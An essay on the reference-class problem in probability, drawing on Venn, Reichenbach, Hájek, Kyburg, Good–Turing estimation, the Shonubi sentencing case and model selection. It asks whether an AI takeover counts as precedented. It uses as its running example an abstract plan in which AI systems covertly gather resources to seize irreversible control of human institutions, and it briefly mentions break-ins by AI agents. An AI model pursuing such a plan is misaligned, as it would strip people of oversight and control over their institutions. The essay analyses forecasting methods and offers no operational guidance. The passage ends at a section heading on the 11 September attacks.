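# Is a plan new or has it been done before? The reference-class problem in judging attacks and AI takeover

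## How one plan can look both routine and unprecedented

One way to judge a new case is to group it with earlier cases, called a reference class, and look at how those turned out. The reference-class problem is that every case belongs to many classes, these lead to different answers, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. Insurers face this problem when they price life insurance, and judges face it when they estimate what a defendant probably did. Security analysts face it when they ask whether anyone has tried a certain attack before, as does anyone who asks the same about an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain irreversible control over human institutions.

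Two people can agree on every fact of history and still disagree about whether a takeover has precedents. One calls it the oldest kind of plan there is, since ambitious groups have always gathered strength in secret and struck when they were ready. The other says nothing like it has ever happened. They differ in description level, meaning how much detail each uses to describe the plan.

### One plan at four levels

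Suppose someone describes the same takeover plan four times, adding detail each time. Only the amount of detail matters here, so the targets and means can stay abstract.

| How the plan reads | Earlier cases that fit |
|---|---|
| Gain resources and avoid detection | Too many to count |
| Gather resources in secret, then use them to seize control of a state | Many coups and conspiracies |
| AI systems gather resources in secret, then use them to gain a control over human institutions that people cannot reverse | None |
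| One particular AI system takes listed resources from listed targets, by listed means, in a set order and on set dates, until it has that control | None, and none possible |

Many past plans fit the description "gain resources and avoid detection", including those of embezzlers, spies, smugglers, and companies that buy farmland through intermediaries before announcing a theme park. If the resources must also go towards seizing a state, the remaining examples are coups and conspiracies, which are still numerous and include plenty of failures. If the actors must be AI systems and their control permanent, history contains no examples. The fully specified plan has no precedent either, but that is because its description includes its own dates and targets, which no earlier event could have matched.

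This pattern occurs because a plan can only be precedented or unprecedented relative to a description. A description here is a list of features, and an earlier event is a precedent for the plan under that description if it has every feature on the list. The plan is *precedented* under the description if there is at least one such event, and *novel*, or unprecedented, if there is none.

Let P(D) be the set of past events that have every feature in the list D. Adding a feature f can remove events from this set but can't add any, so P(D + f) ⊆ P(D). As a writer adds detail to a plan, the verdict can therefore change from precedented to novel, but not back. For the takeover plan, it changes somewhere between "seize control of a state" and "AI systems gain permanent control over human institutions".

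Every action in history is a precedent for a plan described only as "an actor does something", but nothing is a precedent once the description includes the date, the names and every step. Even this morning's bus ride was unprecedented if its description includes the date and the passengers. Because these verdicts would hold for any plan, they give no information about this one. An argument that relies on novelty therefore needs a level of detail between these extremes, and a reason for choosing it.

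The point where a plan starts to look new also depends on which details the writer adds first. The step from seizing a state to an AI takeover adds two main features at once, that the actors are AI systems and that people cannot reverse the result. If the writer adds only the AI actors to the broadest version, it becomes "AI systems gain resources and avoid detection". The break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2025 and 2026 are possible precedents for that (an agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps). If the writer adds only irreversibility to the seizure of a state, some conquests qualify, at least if a few centuries count as irreversible. The combination therefore has no precedent even though each feature has some. A long enough list of features always contains a combination that nobody has seen, so this is less remarkable than it sounds.

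### John Smith and his many classes

The English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty in 1876 with the question of whether John Smith, a man of fifty, will live to sixty-one. Suppose that eight in ten men of fifty live another eleven years. Judged only as a man of fifty, Smith has an 80% chance. But he is also English and has tuberculosis, and each of these attributes puts him in another class with its own death rate. Venn thought the choice of class largely arbitrary, in the sense that logic alone gives no reason to prefer one to another.

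In a variant of the case, John Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, and someone wants to know whether he will survive another year. In Venn's illustrative figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes and all three figures can be correct, so the answer can range from 20 to 98 in 100 depending on which class is used.

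Venn distinguished a mild form of the problem from an aggravated one. In the mild form, each class contains the next, as mammals include men and men include Englishmen. Statistics for the wider classes are less apt, but Venn did not expect them to conflict very seriously. In the aggravated form, the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. The first statistic is a reason for Smith, a consumptive Englishman, to stay away, and the second is a reason for him to go. Both could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen recovered there or nearly all died.

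An AI takeover would belong to both "secret seizures of power" and "unauthorised actions by AI agents", two classes that overlap without either containing the other. People who disagree about which features of a takeover matter may therefore compare it with different cases. Someone who reasons from coups will study armies, elites and succession, while someone who reasons from the conduct of AI agents will study software, access and monitoring. Their estimates could differ widely even if neither has made a factual error.

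Even the mild form of the problem causes trouble for verdicts of novelty, which Venn had no reason to consider. The four descriptions of the takeover plan are nested, like men and mammals. A death rate can change by a few points as the class widens and still be of some use to an insurer. But a verdict of novelty is a yes or a no, so if widening the class changes it at all, it reverses it.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach later gave the problem its name. He wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single future event, "we must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class". The same event fits many classes, which give it different probabilities. Reichenbach also proposed a rule for choosing among them, which is better discussed alongside attempts to apply it.

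### Two problems under one name

Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, argued in 2007 that two separate problems share Reichenbach's label. The metaphysical problem is what John Smith's probability of survival really is. If one true number exists, at most one of the competing figures is correct, and some fact about the world ought to determine which. The epistemological problem is what a person should believe and do when the figures differ. An insurer, for example, has to quote Smith a premium whether or not a true number exists.

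Many philosophers had treated the reference-class problem as a special defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is how often an outcome occurs within some class. Hájek replied that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability have a form of the problem too. Other versions avoid it, but Hájek thought they leave unclear why anyone should use a probability to plan a life or set an insurance premium. On one such account, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and any set of degrees is allowed as long as they are consistent with one another. A person could then give Smith an 80% chance or a 20% chance without consulting a class. Hájek called such accounts "no-theory" theories.

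Hájek's solution to the metaphysical problem was to stop looking for a single probability. Textbooks usually start from the plain probability of A and define the probability of A given B as a ratio, P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek instead took the conditional probability, P(A given B), as basic. On this view, a probability always needs both an A and a B, just as "taller than" needs two things to compare. The probability that John Smith survives given that he is a man of thirty is one quantity, and the probability that he survives given that he has cancer is another, so both can be correct without conflict.

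Hájek conceded that the epistemological problem remains. Someone who knows that Smith is a man of thirty, an Indian resident and a cancer patient has several true conditional probabilities and still has to decide which one to act on. The natural answer is to condition on everything known about Smith, but there may be no earlier cases that fit a description that detailed.

*Precedented* and *novel* are also relative to a reference class. The question "Is a takeover precedented?" is incomplete until someone specifies the class, and specifying it removes the metaphysical puzzle. A takeover is precedented as a covert bid for power and novel as a permanent seizure of control by AI systems. Hájek's move doesn't settle which of these descriptions should shape anyone's expectations, which is the question people arguing about AI risk care about.

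*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Reichenbach's passage but argues that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". On its account, people construct probabilities with prediction methods, and they trust a method because it is calibrated on some set of cases, so that, for example, events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so a forecaster can pick one expected to be calibrated on the set that matters for their purpose.

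Judging a forecasting method by its calibration works well for a life insurer. The company knows which people its forecasts must cover, and a mistake shows up in the accounts within a few years. Calibration helps much less with an AI takeover. A forecaster could check a method against coups, or against incidents with AI agents, but would still have to argue that good calibration there carries over to a takeover, which differs from both. So the forecaster again has to choose a reference class, this time when deciding which cases to check the method against.

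### From a missing class to a verdict

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among the members of a reference class, or k/n for k successes in n cases. Calling a plan novel is the limiting case, in which n is zero. Judgments of novelty therefore depend on the reference class just as base rates do, since changing the class changes n and may change the judgment.

The phrase "nobody has done it before" is ambiguous. It may mean that many have tried and all have failed, which is a success rate of 0/n and evidence of difficulty that gets stronger as n grows. It could also mean that nobody has been in a position to try, in which case the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. If the plan is described as seizing a state, there have been many attempts, some successful and some not. If it is described as an AI takeover in the sense above, there have been no attempts, so the lack of precedent isn't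 evidence that it would be hard or easy.

A single precedent helps less than people might hope. Under the rule of succession, an old formula for reasoning from experience, the chance of another occurrence after m in a row is (m + 1)/(m + 2), which is 2/3 after one occurrence. The economist W. S. Jevons accepted this result. If a person sees a shark for the first time and notices a little pilot fish swimming with it, he said, the odds are 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. Venn objected that nobody can tell from one sighting what would count as the same thing happening again. It's unclear whether the pilot fish must swim in front and at the same distance, or whether the latitude, the season and the species of shark matter. Similarly, observers can agree on what happened in the first incident in which an AI system does something alarming, but disagree about what it is a precedent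 for.

In *Reviving Frequentism*, Hubert (2020) describes a box of 1,000 balls, of which 500 are blue, 300 green and 200 red. Describing the balls by colour applies a function that maps many different balls to the same value, and Hubert stresses that such functions only abstract from detail. Suppose we also number the balls and draw a few, putting each one back. If the next draw is ball 417, which is blue, its number almost certainly hasn't come up before but its colour almost certainly has, and nothing about the ball determines which of these we should report.

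Hubert, who defends a version of frequentism, also argues that physics supplies one privileged space underneath all such abstractions, made up of the exact positions and momenta of every particle. If he is right, the most detailed level of description is not arbitrary. But it is the least useful level for judging novelty, because practically nothing repeats in that much detail, so someone still has to choose how coarse a description to use.

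### Counting new types in a log of twenty attacks

Statistics has a method for estimating how much novelty to expect, and it makes the dependence on description visible in numbers. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a log holds N cases sorted into types, and n₁ of those types have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet in the log is

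n₁ / N.

If any one case in the log had been the last to arrive, it would have been of a new type exactly when no other case in the log shares its type. The share of cases that meet this condition is n₁/N. If the next case resembles one picked at random from the log, n₁/N is also a fair guess at the chance that it will be of a new type.

Suppose a log lists 20 attacks. An analyst who sorts them only by what the attacker wanted gets three types: 9 thefts, 7 disruptions and 4 cases of spying. A second analyst sorts them by both what the attacker wanted and the kind of organisation attacked, and gets nine types, containing 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 attacks. A third sorts them by every detail, including the date, the victim and each step, and gets 20 types with one attack each.

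| Description of the attacks | Types | Types seen once (n₁) | Estimated chance that the next attack is new (n₁/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim only | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Aim and kind of organisation | 9 | 4 | 20% |
| Everything on record | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The attacks are the same and so is the formula. Only the sorting differs, and the estimate runs from 0% to 100%.

With a log this short, the estimate is rough. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites a proof that, with high probability, the estimate falls within about 1/√N of the truth, where N is the number of cases, leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors. For 20 cases, 1/√N is about 0.22, so the possible error is as large as the middle estimate. For 2,000 cases, it would be about 0.02. A longer log would therefore make the estimate more precise for any one way of sorting the attacks, but it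 wouldn't close the gap between different ways of sorting them. If every detail is recorded, the estimate is 100% after 20 attacks and still 100% after 2,000.

The 0% estimate is especially doubtful, because an attack type that makes up one attack in a hundred will be missing from a log of 20 about 82% of the time (0.99 to the twentieth power). A log without singletons is therefore weak evidence that no further types exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), a mathematical treatment of such estimates, notes that an estimator of the chance of a new type needs assumptions about how the cases arise, since without them no estimator is reliable for every source of cases. It adds that the problem is more delicate for rare events, which are what people who worry about large attacks have in mind.

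Software testers face the same choice. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. Böhme borrows terms from ecology, treating each input as an animal and the behaviour it triggers as its species. Biologists in a rain forest already have a classification, but testers have to choose one. They can say that an input belongs to a new species when it runs a line of code that no earlier input ran, takes a new path through the code, or causes a new kind of crash. An input that runs only familiar lines may still run them in a new order, which makes it old by the first definition and new by the second. Böhme lists these definitions as options that depend on what the tester wants to know.

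Böhme also uses the Good–Turing estimate to bound the chance of events nobody has yet seen. Suppose a long run of tests has exposed no error, and count "exposes an error" as its own species. An error would then be something new, so the chance that the next input exposes one can be no greater than the chance that the next input is new in any way, which is what Good–Turing estimates. The attack log contains no takeover, so the same reasoning gives a ceiling on the chance that the next attack is one. That ceiling is 0%, 20% or 100%, depending on the analyst. Twenty attacks are far too few to justify 0%, and 100% rules nothing out.

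A further assumption is that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. Böhme warns that this fails for programs that remember earlier inputs, and suggests restoring the program to the same state before every test. Nobody can reset the world between attacks, and attackers copy what worked last time while defenders close the gap that let them in. Even if analysts agreed on how to sort attacks, last year's rate of surprises might be a poor guide to next year's.

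Kalai and Vempala were studying language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they too had to choose a level before they could count anything. They wanted to know how often a model will state falsehoods, so they counted facts rather than strings of words, because a single fact has many wordings. Older models that predicted each word from the two before it could have accurate word-by-word probabilities, and so pass a test at the level of words, while still producing mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore defined their test at the level of meaning. Their purpose gave them a reason to prefer one level over the other, which an analyst asked only whether an attack is "new" does not have.

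### The argument from learned habits

One argument that present AI systems cannot carry out a takeover also depends on a choice of level of description. It draws on a view about planning that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued for. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun said in January 2026 that people can plan because they can predict the consequences of their actions. In April he told an audience at Brown University that almost none of the AI systems then acting in the world could predict the outcome of what they did. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he wants systems with a "world model", which predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. He said that acting without foresight "might be dangerous". But his view can also be used to reassure, since a system that cannot work out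 consequences for itself seems to have only learned patterns to fall back on.

One reassuring argument about AI takeover is valid only if "precedent" refers to the same level of description in both of its premises. The first premise is that a language model learns many habits from the record of what people have written and done, and habits cover only what has precedents. The second is that a takeover has no precedent. The conclusion is that a model that runs on habits cannot produce a takeover, however good its habits become.

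## Choosing a class for one person: a rodeo gatecrasher and a convicted smuggler

A defender of the argument from learned habits needs a reason to prefer one description of a takeover to another. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for a closely related task, choosing the reference class for one person. Two good tests of these rules are an invented puzzle with numbers that can be checked by hand and a drug prosecution in which the choice of class could add several years to a prison sentence.

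### Did Alfred pay?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the rodeo puzzle in 1977. Some people at a rodeo got in without paying, and the only evidence about whether any one person paid is statistical. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) quotes a later version by the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in which 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid. One attendee, Alfred, is the only person there who is both Canadian and a former Boy Scout.

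| Class | Members | Members who paid | Chance that a member didn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

Bolinger argued that the evidence supports several different probabilities, so a rational person must first work out which of the groups Alfred belongs to is most relevant. Roth and Tolbert add that the most specific class, Canadian scouts, is no use because Alfred is its only member.

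We can work out from the printed figures that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer (9 + 2 − 10 = 1) must be both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both. The chance that he didn't pay is therefore 0, which doesn't match the figure for any of the three classes.

This is probably an accident of the numbers. If 20 people had paid, the nine scouts and two Canadians could all be different people, and the puzzle would come back. Still, the example shows that combining classes can sometimes give an answer when choosing among them can't. All three rates in the table are correct, but someone who uses only one throws away the totals that prove Alfred paid.

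### The heroin nobody weighed

On 10 December 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy airport in New York stopped Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen living in New Jersey, who had flown in from Lagos via Amsterdam. Over two days in detention he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin, and a jury later convicted him of importing it.

There was good evidence that Shonubi had smuggled heroin before. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reviewed it in *United States v. Shonubi* (1993). His work records showed absences for eight trips in 15 months, but his passport showed only five, which suggested a second passport. He earned $12,000 a year collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge and couldn't explain how he had paid for eight tickets at $900 or more each. The court accepted that he had carried heroin on all eight trips, but nobody knew how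 much he had carried on the first seven.

The amount mattered because federal guidelines tied the prison term to the total weight, including heroin from trips that prosecutors had never charged. The range was 78 to 97 months for 427.4 grams alone and 151 to 188 months for three to ten kilograms. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 by eight, got 3,419.2 grams and imposed 151 months. The appeals court threw the sentence out, calling the extrapolation "surmise and conjecture". It required "specific evidence" of quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

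Weinstein then held a much longer hearing. He obtained records of how much heroin officers had seized from 117 other Nigerian swallowers at the same airport during the period of Shonubi's trips. He also heard from several statisticians, whose estimates appear in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Shonubi* (1997).

| Who made the estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government's expert | Draw seven of the 117 loads at random and add them up, 100,000 times | 75% chance of more than 2,712.6 g on the seven earlier trips |
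| Panel appointed by the court | Start with the smallest of the 117 loads and build up to 427.4 g, either in equal steps or more slowly at first | 1,930 g or 1,479 g over all eight trips |
| Judge Weinstein | Multiply a low guess at each load by the chance that Shonubi carried heroin on that trip | 752 g, 1,964 g or 2,110 g, depending on the standard of proof |

Adding the last load to the government expert's figure gives 3,140 grams, which falls in the bracket for three to ten kilograms. Both of the panel's totals fall in the bracket below. The expert and the panel used the same 117 people but disagreed about what Shonubi's earlier trips were examples of. The expert treated them as ordinary smuggling trips, with loads that averaged 432.1 grams, while the panel treated them as a beginner's trips. One of the panel's members, David Schum, had put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons,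 thought about what swallowing them would involve, and concluded that smugglers have to work up to such a load. "An early smuggling trip" is a more detailed description than "a smuggling trip", and using it lowers the estimate by more than a kilogram.

Weinstein settled on a total between one and three kilograms, added the penalty the appeals court had required for lying at trial, and again imposed a sentence of 151 months.

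In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), the mathematician James Franklin asked why the comparison group should be Nigerian smugglers at the airport rather than, say, toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. A rule for choosing classes should explain why the toll collectors are a silly choice.

A more serious alternative is the class of smugglers who got through. Officers had caught all 117 people in the comparison group, but nobody had caught Shonubi on his first seven trips. If a heavier load makes capture more likely, the 117 loads are heavier than the load on a typical successful trip. Michael Finkelstein, the defence's statistician, made a related contrast between sampling balloons and sampling trips. A chemist had estimated the weight of the heroin from Shonubi's last trip by picking four of the 103 balloons at random and multiplying up,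 and the random choice protected the result from bias. Nobody had picked trips at random, so the reason one trip came to light might be connected with the amount carried. The court thought this applied with special force to the 117 smugglers.

The court threw out the sentence a second time. It conceded that the records of 117 other people "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but said they were not specific evidence of what Shonubi had done. Because the guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as if the defendant had been convicted of it, the court held that judges needed better evidence before relying on such conduct. It ordered a sentence based on 427.4 grams plus the penalty for perjury. Weinstein complied and reduced the sentence, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997). More than twenty years later, the Second Circuit still required specific evidence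 of quantity in *United States v. Pauling* (2019).

The final figure is a bad estimate of how much heroin Shonubi carried, because it counts nothing for seven trips on which the court itself believed he had carried some. But the court was deciding what a judge may punish, which is a different question. Its demand for specific evidence also did not remove the need for a class. Weinstein's first calculation relied only on Shonubi's own conduct, and the court rejected it because one known load is a poor guide to seven unknown ones.

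### Reichenbach's rule and Kyburg's repairs

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which explains quite well why Weinstein used the 117 smugglers. All airline passengers are too broad a class. All smugglers are a narrower one, and Nigerian heroin swallowers at one airport in one period are narrower still, with 117 recorded loads to average.

It is less clear why Weinstein should have stopped there. He could have narrowed the class further to swallowers with steady jobs, or to those who had changed planes in Amsterdam. Hájek objected that reliability comes in degrees, so the rule leaves open how small a class may get. Statistics can at least measure how much precision is lost by narrowing. As Franklin notes, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting 117 smugglers down to 13 would make it about three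 times as large. The rule leaves whoever applies it to judge whether the closer match is worth the larger error.

Hájek's other objection was that some classes can't be ranked by narrowness, as in Alfred's case. Scouts and Canadians are both narrower classes than the whole crowd, but neither contains the other. According to Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Reichenbach himself advised making no judgment in such cases.

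The philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, stated the rule precisely enough to apply mechanically. Alfred's chance of having a property is x if four conditions hold:

1. The statement in question is known to be true exactly when Alfred has the property.
2. Alfred is known to belong to some class R.
3. The proportion of R with the property is known to be x.
4. Any other class known to contain Alfred, and known to have a different proportion, is also known to contain the whole of R.

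The fourth condition favors narrower classes because it lets an analyst use a class only if every class with a different proportion is wider. To apply it, the analyst lists every class that contains Alfred and compares them in pairs. When two proportions differ, the analyst drops the wider class, or both classes if neither contains the other. The whole crowd is dropped after comparison with the scouts, and the scouts and Canadians are then both dropped, which leaves no class to use.

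Kyburg's remedy was to replace single figures with ranges. If nothing is known about a class, its range is 0 to 1. Two ranges count as conflicting only when neither lies inside the other. This solves a problem for Reichenbach. The narrowest class that contains Alfred is always Alfred alone, and the proportion of payers in it must be 0 or 1. If nobody knows which, the range is 0 to 1. Every other range lies inside that one, so the class of one doesn't conflict with any other class and can't displace a more informative one.

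Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, programmed a version of these rules and illustrated them with baseball. Suppose the New York Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games, and a forecaster wants the odds for a home game with a particular pitcher and batter. If there are no records of that pairing, the forecaster uses the figure for home games. Suppose instead that there are records, and the range is 10% to 60% for the narrower class and 40% to 80% for the wider one. These ranges conflict, so the forecaster uses the narrower class.

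If neither of two conflicting classes contains the other, Loui looks for a third class. For Alfred, one option is to pair each of the ten scouts with each of the three Canadians, which makes 30 pairs, and keep only the pairs whose members behaved alike. In 18 of those pairs both people paid, and in one pair neither did. Alfred, considered as a scout and as a Canadian, must have behaved like himself, so his chance of not having paid comes out at 1 in 19, or about 5%. The general formula, for rates x and y in the two classes, is

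xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy).

Loui acknowledges that this assumes a kind of independence, and that any direct knowledge of the overlap must override it. Here the totals show that the only Canadian scout paid, so the probability falls from 5% to 0.

Thorn suggests a more cautious answer for some conflicts. If two classes give 0.4 and 0.6 and nothing else bears on the matter, it seems reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between them. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* also argues that an informative conclusion is often possible without good data on the overlap. Applied to scouts and Canadians alone, Thorn's suggestion puts Alfred's chance of not having paid between 0.1 and 0.33, but the true answer lies outside that range. This doesn't refute the suggestion, which applies only when nothing else bears on the matter, but it does mean that someone has to check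 everything else first.

A stranger difficulty, which Kyburg noticed in 1961, comes from classes made by joining unrelated things with "or". In Thorn's example, the question is whether Flint, a neighbour's dachshund, will live to twelve. Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve form a class that is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve. If the class instead joins Flint with the dachshunds that did reach twelve, the forecast becomes nearly certain survival. Someone can construct such classes for any prediction. They could group a new plot with every failed coup, or with every successful one, and the plot would belong to both classes.

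Nobody would accept such a class, but its narrowness gives no reason to reject it. Kyburg and others therefore limited the rule to "projectable" properties, roughly those that support generalising from known cases to new ones. Thorn complains that they never explained what makes a property projectable, and proposes a test of relevance. Without such a test, anyone using the formal rule must already know which descriptions are sensible.

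In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996) propose a method that doesn't require choosing a class. They consider every possible world that fits what a person knows, treat all of them as equally likely, and calculate the share in which a statement is true. If all that a doctor knows is that Eric has jaundice and that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, the method puts Eric's chance of hepatitis at about 80%, as Reichenbach's rule would. But someone still has to choose how to describe the possibilities, and the result depends on that choice. With no other information, Alfred has an even chance of not having paid if the options are "paid" and "didn't pay", but a one in three chance if they are "paid in cash", "paid by cheque" and "didn't pay". Thorn remarks that a related method is similarly sensitive to how people represent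 its inputs.

### Which details make a difference?

Toll collectors seem the wrong class for Shonubi because collecting tolls has nothing to do with how much heroin a smuggler swallows. The philosopher Wesley Salmon built a rule on this idea. A class is homogeneous if no further division of it would change the probability of the outcome, and Salmon advised using the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. Only relevant details narrow the class, so there is no need to keep narrowing it until only one person remains.

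But nobody can confirm that a class is homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert point out that the condition covers every possible division, which is more than anyone can check with finite data and computing time. The ten scouts, for example, can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. Because one scout didn't pay, every division has one group with a non-payment rate of zero and another with a rate above 10%. Most of these differences presumably mean nothing, since they would appear even if every scout had the same underlying chance of not paying. But ten people are too few to show which divisions, if any, reflect a real difference.

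In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2009) treats the choice of class as a familiar problem in statistics. Suppose a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. To win, she tries to show that the spill at least doubled her risk, so she wants her risk before the spill to look low. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company points out that she smokes, which puts her in a class with a higher starting risk. Cheng compares choosing a class to fitting a curve through scattered points. A straight line may miss a real bend, but a curve that passes through every point also fits the random noise and will predict new points badly, which statisticians call overfitting. Cheng thinks an overly narrow class is an overfitted model, and that statisticians' methods for choosing between models can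 also be used to choose between classes.

One such method, which Franklin reports that Cheng recommended, is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. Its formula is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data. L is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data when those quantities have their best-fitting values, and ln is the natural logarithm. A lower score is better. A closer fit lowers the score, and each extra estimated quantity raises it by two points.

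The rodeo figures are complete enough to try this out. Each model below divides the crowd into classes and estimates the share of each class that paid.

| How the model divides the 1,000 people | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class for everyone | 1 | −56.00 | 114.0 |
| Canadians and everyone else | 2 | −48.48 | 101.0 |
| Scouts and everyone else | 2 | −11.15 | 26.3 |
| Each person in a class of their own | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000.0 |

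The last model fits perfectly but has by far the worst score, so the scoring protects against overfitting as Cheng wanted. The scout model scores much better than the Canadian one because knowing who the scouts are accounts for nearly all the payments. An analyst choosing between those two classes would therefore give Alfred a 0.1 chance of not having paid, which is closer to the truth than 0.33. This is an improvement on Reichenbach's rule, which gave no guidance here.

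The protection is incomplete, however, because AIC adds two points for each estimated rate, whether the rate describes 988 people or one. A model can therefore score well overall even if one of its classes is tiny. Dividing the crowd by both attributes makes four classes and gives a score of 17.1, the best so far, even though Alfred is alone in his class.

It also matters whether someone chose the classes before or after seeing the data. Suppose an analyst looks up who paid, then divides the crowd into the ten who paid and the 990 who didn't. This model needs two rates, fits perfectly and has an AIC of 4, lower than every other model's. But it is useless for predictions about a person whose payment is in doubt. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that criteria like AIC can't correct for overfitting when knowledge of the data has shaped the model, or when there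 are too many candidate models and no good reason for considering some of them. Lawyers who try class after class until one helps their client could cause both problems.

Cheng claimed only to offer a practical solution for courts. Nobody knows how to find the best model of anything, but a court needs to decide only which of two proposed classes is better. Franklin replied that AIC was a respectable choice with shaky foundations. It works well in physics, where people have reason to expect simple laws, but it's less clear that a simple model is best for something as complicated as an economy. Franklin preferred to ask which features correlate with the outcome. The right class then consists of the cases that share all the relevant features, provided there are enough such cases.

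When there aren't enough cases, the wider classes may conflict, as Venn's English people and consumptives did. Franklin calls this problem unsolved and says the parties may have to argue about which feature matters more to the outcome. He ignored Shonubi's day job because of a sensible prior belief that toll collecting doesn't affect the size of a load. That belief came from general knowledge, not from a calculation on the 117 loads.

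AIC can't settle whether to compare an AI takeover with coups or with incidents involving AI agents, because its scores are comparable only when both models describe the same data. The woman's class and the company's class can both go into models of who gets cancer in one population, but a model of coups and a model of software incidents cover different cases and outcomes.

### What two disagreeing models can teach each other

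Insurers, hospitals and parole boards rarely make just one forecast. They use a model that produces a forecast for everyone. Roth and Tolbert show that these large numbers make the reference-class problem easier, even though two such models can fit the known statistics equally well and still disagree about a great many individuals.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether a patient will return within twelve weeks of going home. Both models have passed every test the staff have thought of. Among women, among smokers and among patients over seventy, each model's average forecast is close to the share of patients who came back. A model can feasibly pass many such tests at once, even when the classes overlap. But the two models' forecasts still differ by more than ε for at least a fraction ε of patients, where ε is a small tolerance such as 0.05.

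The staff first identify all the patients for whom the two models' forecasts differ by more than ε. They then divide these patients into two groups according to which model's forecast is higher, because otherwise the differences could cancel out. At least one group must contain ε/2 or more of all patients, which makes it large enough to study.

Within that group, one model's average forecast is more than ε above the other's. The share of patients who came back can't be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model is wrong about this group by more than ε/2. If the first model averages 30%, the second averages 50% and 48% of the group came back, the first is 18 points too low. If 40% came back, both models are wrong by 10 points.

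The staff can then shift the faulty model's forecasts for that group towards the observed rate. This lowers the model's mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the two models still disagree too often, the staff repeat the procedure with a new group. Each repair lowers the error by at least a certain amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. When it does, the models differ by more than ε for at most a fraction ε of patients, and neither is less accurate than when it started. Roth and Tolbert put the requirements at roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 cases for models that start out fairly accurate, with a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

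The staff never had to decide in advance which class was right. The models' disagreement identified a group of patients that nobody had thought to test, and the outcomes in that group showed which model to correct. Weinstein was in a much worse position because his experts disagreed about the loads on trips that nobody had intercepted. There were no outcomes to test their estimates against, and more arrest records would not have supplied any.

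The method also fails when there is only one case. Suppose one forecaster gives Alfred a 0.1 chance of not having paid and another gives him 0.33. They disagree only about Alfred, so the non-payment rate in that group must be 0 or 1. Alfred turns out to have paid, which both forecasters had considered likely. A single outcome can slightly favour one forecast, but it can't show that either probability was wrong, whereas the outcomes of 2,000 patients could. Roth and Tolbert accept this and say the problem remains for individual predictions.

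Two forecasters could likewise give a takeover a 2% chance and a 60% chance while agreeing about every coup and every software incident on record, which would leave them no past disagreements to examine. Even a huge amount of data on other events might not help, because the procedure allows the final models' predictions to differ on a fraction ε of cases, and an event unlike anything in the data could easily be one of them.

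Kyburg would object to treating a takeover as special merely because it is unique. He argued that even a coin toss is unique. People can repeat it only in all relevant respects, and they learn from experience which respects are relevant. Long experience with coins has taught them that the date and the choice of coin don't matter, though a second head on the coin would. Nobody has comparable experience of takeovers, so the record can't show how much a given difference between a takeover and a coup matters.

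## The attacks of 11 September 2001

By 2001 airline security officials had decades of experience with hijackings, far more than anyone has with AI takeovers. They had learned that hijackers usually wanted hostages to bargain with, or a flight to somewhere else. On 11 September, nineteen members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist group, instead seized four airliners in the United States to use as weapons. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died.

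### Every pair of features had a precedent

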